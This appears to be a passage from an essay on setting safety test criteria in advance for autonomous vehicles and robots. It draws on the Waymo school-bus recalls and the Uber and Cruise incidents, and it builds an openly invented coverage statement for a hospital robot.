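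Problems can arise after a first correction, as Waymo's record shows. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature caused no trouble until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what others will do. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in its way, and they drove on while its stop arm was still out. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions.

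Waymo installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". The recall report doesn't describe the validation, the criteria for passing it, or how Waymo had tested the August release. Running a fixed set of school bus trials on every release might have exposed the problem before deployment.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the stop arms.

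This happened after the correction, but for a different reason. A criterion based on the cause Waymo's engineers diagnosed in October would require the car not to prioritize clearing the way over waiting for the bus, and the January car could have met it. A criterion that requires the car to stay stopped until the stop arm folds in would have failed the car in both cases. Engineers who write a criterion after an incident know the cause and can easily build the criterion around it. Before an incident, they know only which outcomes they want to avoid, and in this case a rule about the outcome would have been better.

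Two later Waymo recalls also each cover a single situation. One is for cars that slow down but don't stop for flooded lanes on faster roads (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)), and the other is for cars that drive at speed through construction zones on freeways (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)). The reports are narrow partly because a recall report has to describe a specific defect. Waymo may have made broader changes to its internal tests.

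### When tests become training data

If the hospital robot falls in a trial, its developers will want to train it on that fall, as Boston Dynamics does with some of Spot's falls. The training may well improve the robot, but the trial is then no longer a fair test.

In an invented example, a robot has 100 separate weak spots, each of which makes it fall in 1 of every 5,000 trials, so it falls in 2 percent of trials overall. In 299 trials it falls six times, each time because of a different weak spot. The developers retrain it until it passes those six trials, but the retraining doesn't help with the other 94 weak spots.

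| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 2% | 1.88% |
| Falls in the original 299 trials | 6 | 0 |
| Expected falls in 299 new trials | 6.0 | 5.6 |

Testers who repeated the original trials on the retrained robot would conclude that its failure rate was below 1 percent. But the robot would have only about a 0.3 percent chance of completing 299 new trials without a failure. In practice, learning to handle one kind of slip may help with others and lower the true rate further, but the original trials can't show whether it did. Kang and colleagues' retraining experiment had a similar result. After retraining, one search found far fewer crashes, but the controller did no better on random starts.

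Trials can lose their independence even if nobody trains on them. If developers try many settings on the same 299 trials and keep the best, they are fitting the controller to those trials. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash has the same weakness, because Uber had changed the software partly in response to that crash.

### A standard that outsiders can use

When Uber's car hit the woman in Tempe, the US had no safety standard for automated driving systems and no official procedure for testing them. Arizona held companies that tested with an operator on board only to the rules for ordinary cars. State law required pedestrians outside a crosswalk to give way and drivers to take care not to hit them, but it didn't require Uber to show that its software could handle a pedestrian in the road.

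NHTSA, the US road safety agency, had asked developers for voluntary safety self-assessments but published no evaluation of them. By the time of the NTSB report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended making the assessments compulsory and having NHTSA evaluate them.

In Austin, by contrast, the law didn't prevent Waymo cars from illegally passing school buses, but the people affected could show that it had happened. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its signals on, and Austin's buses carry cameras that record anyone who doesn't. The school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars without needing access to their software. It also reported five violations in November and another on 1 December, after the updates, according to CBT News, although some of the November cases may have come before the last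 cars were updated.

The law requires cars to stop for stopped school buses, but it doesn't specify how many violations make a correction inadequate. Waymo said in December 2025 that its updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, 2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the violations it knew of had come after the correction (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

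Neither statement shows whether the correction worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction was complete, and the correction had been in use for almost a year when the inquiry began. If the violations started with the faulty release, most would have come after the correction even if their monthly rate had then fallen by three quarters, and even leaving out the summer holidays. Citations are also a poor measure, because the first violation that Waymo identified didn't lead to one. If Waymo had published a limit beforehand, such as one violation per 10,000 encounters with stopped school buses, outsiders could ask for the number of encounters and check whether Waymo had stayed within it.

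Rules fixed in advance can also help outsiders get that information. NHTSA already required companies to report crashes when the Cruise taxi dragged the pedestrian. That requirement allowed it to impose a consent order over two Cruise reports that left out what happened after the initial impact.

### Objections to early criteria

No list of situations can be complete. Cruise estimated that an event like the one in San Francisco would recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles (TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident*). Showing by driving alone that the true rate is below even once in 10 million miles would take about 30 million miles without such an event. A single staged trial with a dummy on the ground might have revealed the problem, but only if somebody had thought to run it. The objection is weaker in the other two cases, because Uber already trained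 its operators to expect jaywalkers and any list of situations for a city taxi should include school buses.

A fixed target also gives companies a reason to manipulate the measurement. California requires companies to report how often their automated systems disengage and return control. The NTSB cites critics who point out that a company can improve this figure by letting the system operate closer to its limits, which may be more dangerous. The hospital would create the same incentive if it limited how often the safety monitor may intervene and measured nothing else, because the manufacturer could meet the limit by making the monitor less sensitive.

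Criteria fixed before deployment can be wrong. Uber limited its software's braking to 7 m/s², although the car could manage about 9 m/s² on that road. If avoiding a crash required harder braking than the limit, the software waited one second before braking, in case of a false alarm. If it could no longer avoid the crash by then, it slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact. These were design limits, not test criteria, but they show how a number chosen for a sensible reason can do harm. Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45, so that report doesn't show what would happen at the old speed.

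Engineers can learn things from incidents that they would not have thought of, but they learn mainly about the kinds that happen often. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in none did the test car hit a pedestrian. A company that based its criteria on this record would have concentrated on being hit from behind. The operators' experience with jaywalkers was a better warning, and it was available without anyone getting hurt.

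### Criteria that can change

The hospital can meet many of these objections by fixing the rules for changing the criteria along with the criteria themselves.

The manufacturer should number and date each version of the criteria and give a copy to someone outside the company before the first trial. It should record which version was used for each test result. If the criteria change during testing, the manufacturer should report the results under both versions, so that readers can see whether the change turned a failure into a pass.

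The decisive tests should be hidden from the developers. An independent tester draws the starting conditions at random and tells the manufacturer only whether the robot passed. If it failed, the tester can then hand over the recordings so the developers can find out why. The developers can use those trials for training, and the tester draws new ones for the next attempt.

It should be harder to loosen the criteria than to tighten them. After a fall, the hospital should be able to restrict where the robot works on the same day, without waiting to learn the cause. Waymo did something similar with flooded roads. By 20 April 2026, it had restricted its operations in bad weather and updated its maps while it was still developing a permanent remedy (NHTSA). A manufacturer that wants looser criteria should have to give its reasons in writing and run new trials.

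This arrangement has weaknesses. A manufacturer can submit a lax threshold on time. Hidden trials come from the same list of situations as the open ones, so they would not have included Cruise's case unless somebody had listed it. They are also hard to keep hidden in a single building. If the hospital has only four ramps, the developers can practise on all of them, which helps this hospital but makes the results less informative for the next one. The tester's independence is also doubtful if the manufacturer chooses and pays the tester.

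### A coverage statement for the hospital robot

The hospital could combine all this in a short document and attach it to the purchase contract. The content of this one is invented.

| Item | Version 1.0, dated before the first official trial |
|---|---|
| Domain | Vinyl and carpet, dry or damp; ramps of up to five degrees; day and night lighting; people walking, on crutches, in wheelchairs or pushing beds; no stairs |
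| Situation cells | 200 combinations of floor, slope, light, load and nearest person; ten are critical, such as "damp ramp, person on crutches nearby" |
| Oracle | A trial fails if the robot falls or touches a person. The log also records stumbles, late arrivals and people who step aside, but these don't decide the result. Two reviewers who don't know the software version judge unclear cases from video |
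| Real trials | 3,688 drawn at random from the operational profile; 368 in each critical cell, with staff or dummies instead of patients; at least one in every other cell |
| Simulated trials | 2,000 in each of the 200 cells. They don't count towards the threshold, but a cell with more than 20 failures becomes critical |
| Threshold | No failures in the real trials. This supports a failure rate below 0.1 percent overall and below 1 percent in each critical cell |
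| Further attempts | After each rejected version, the permitted chance of passing by luck is halved and the number of trials rises accordingly |
| Retest triggers | New network weights; new feet or sensors; a new type of floor; damp floors on more than 6 percent of trips; any fall or contact with a person in use |
| Who may change it | A board with members from the hospital, the patients and the independent tester. The manufacturer may propose changes. Any member can tighten the criteria at once, but loosening them takes a unanimous vote, published reasons and new trials |

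The zero-failure bound sets the numbers of real trials, allowing a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck on the first attempt. The profile series and the ten critical cells require 7,368 real trials in total. At four minutes per trial, four robots walking nonstop would finish them in about five days. The 400,000 simulated trials would take about six and a half hours on a computer that runs 4,096 copies of the robot at once, each at normal speed. Real trials make up less than 2 percent of all trials but supply all the evidence on whether the controller meets the threshold.

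The statement doesn't cover whether serious injuries are rare enough, because no feasible number of trials could show that. The hospital would need a separate argument for that, based mainly on the safety monitor.

Suppose that in the third month the robot falls on a rubber mat that cleaners have put down at a ward entrance. That day, the robot stops using entrances with mats. The board adds a cell for all soft or loose floor coverings, not just that mat. The developers train the robot on mats they choose, and the tester buys different ones for the new trials.

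Even a good robot could easily fail this test. One that fails on average once in 10,000 trials, a tenth of the permitted overall rate, would have only a 48 percent chance of completing all 7,368 trials without a failure. The hospital could reduce this risk by lengthening the profile series to about 5,570 trials and allowing one failure in it. The robot's chance of passing that series would rise from 69 to 89 percent, while a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 percent would still have only a 2.5 percent chance. The board would have to write this change into the statement before the first trial.
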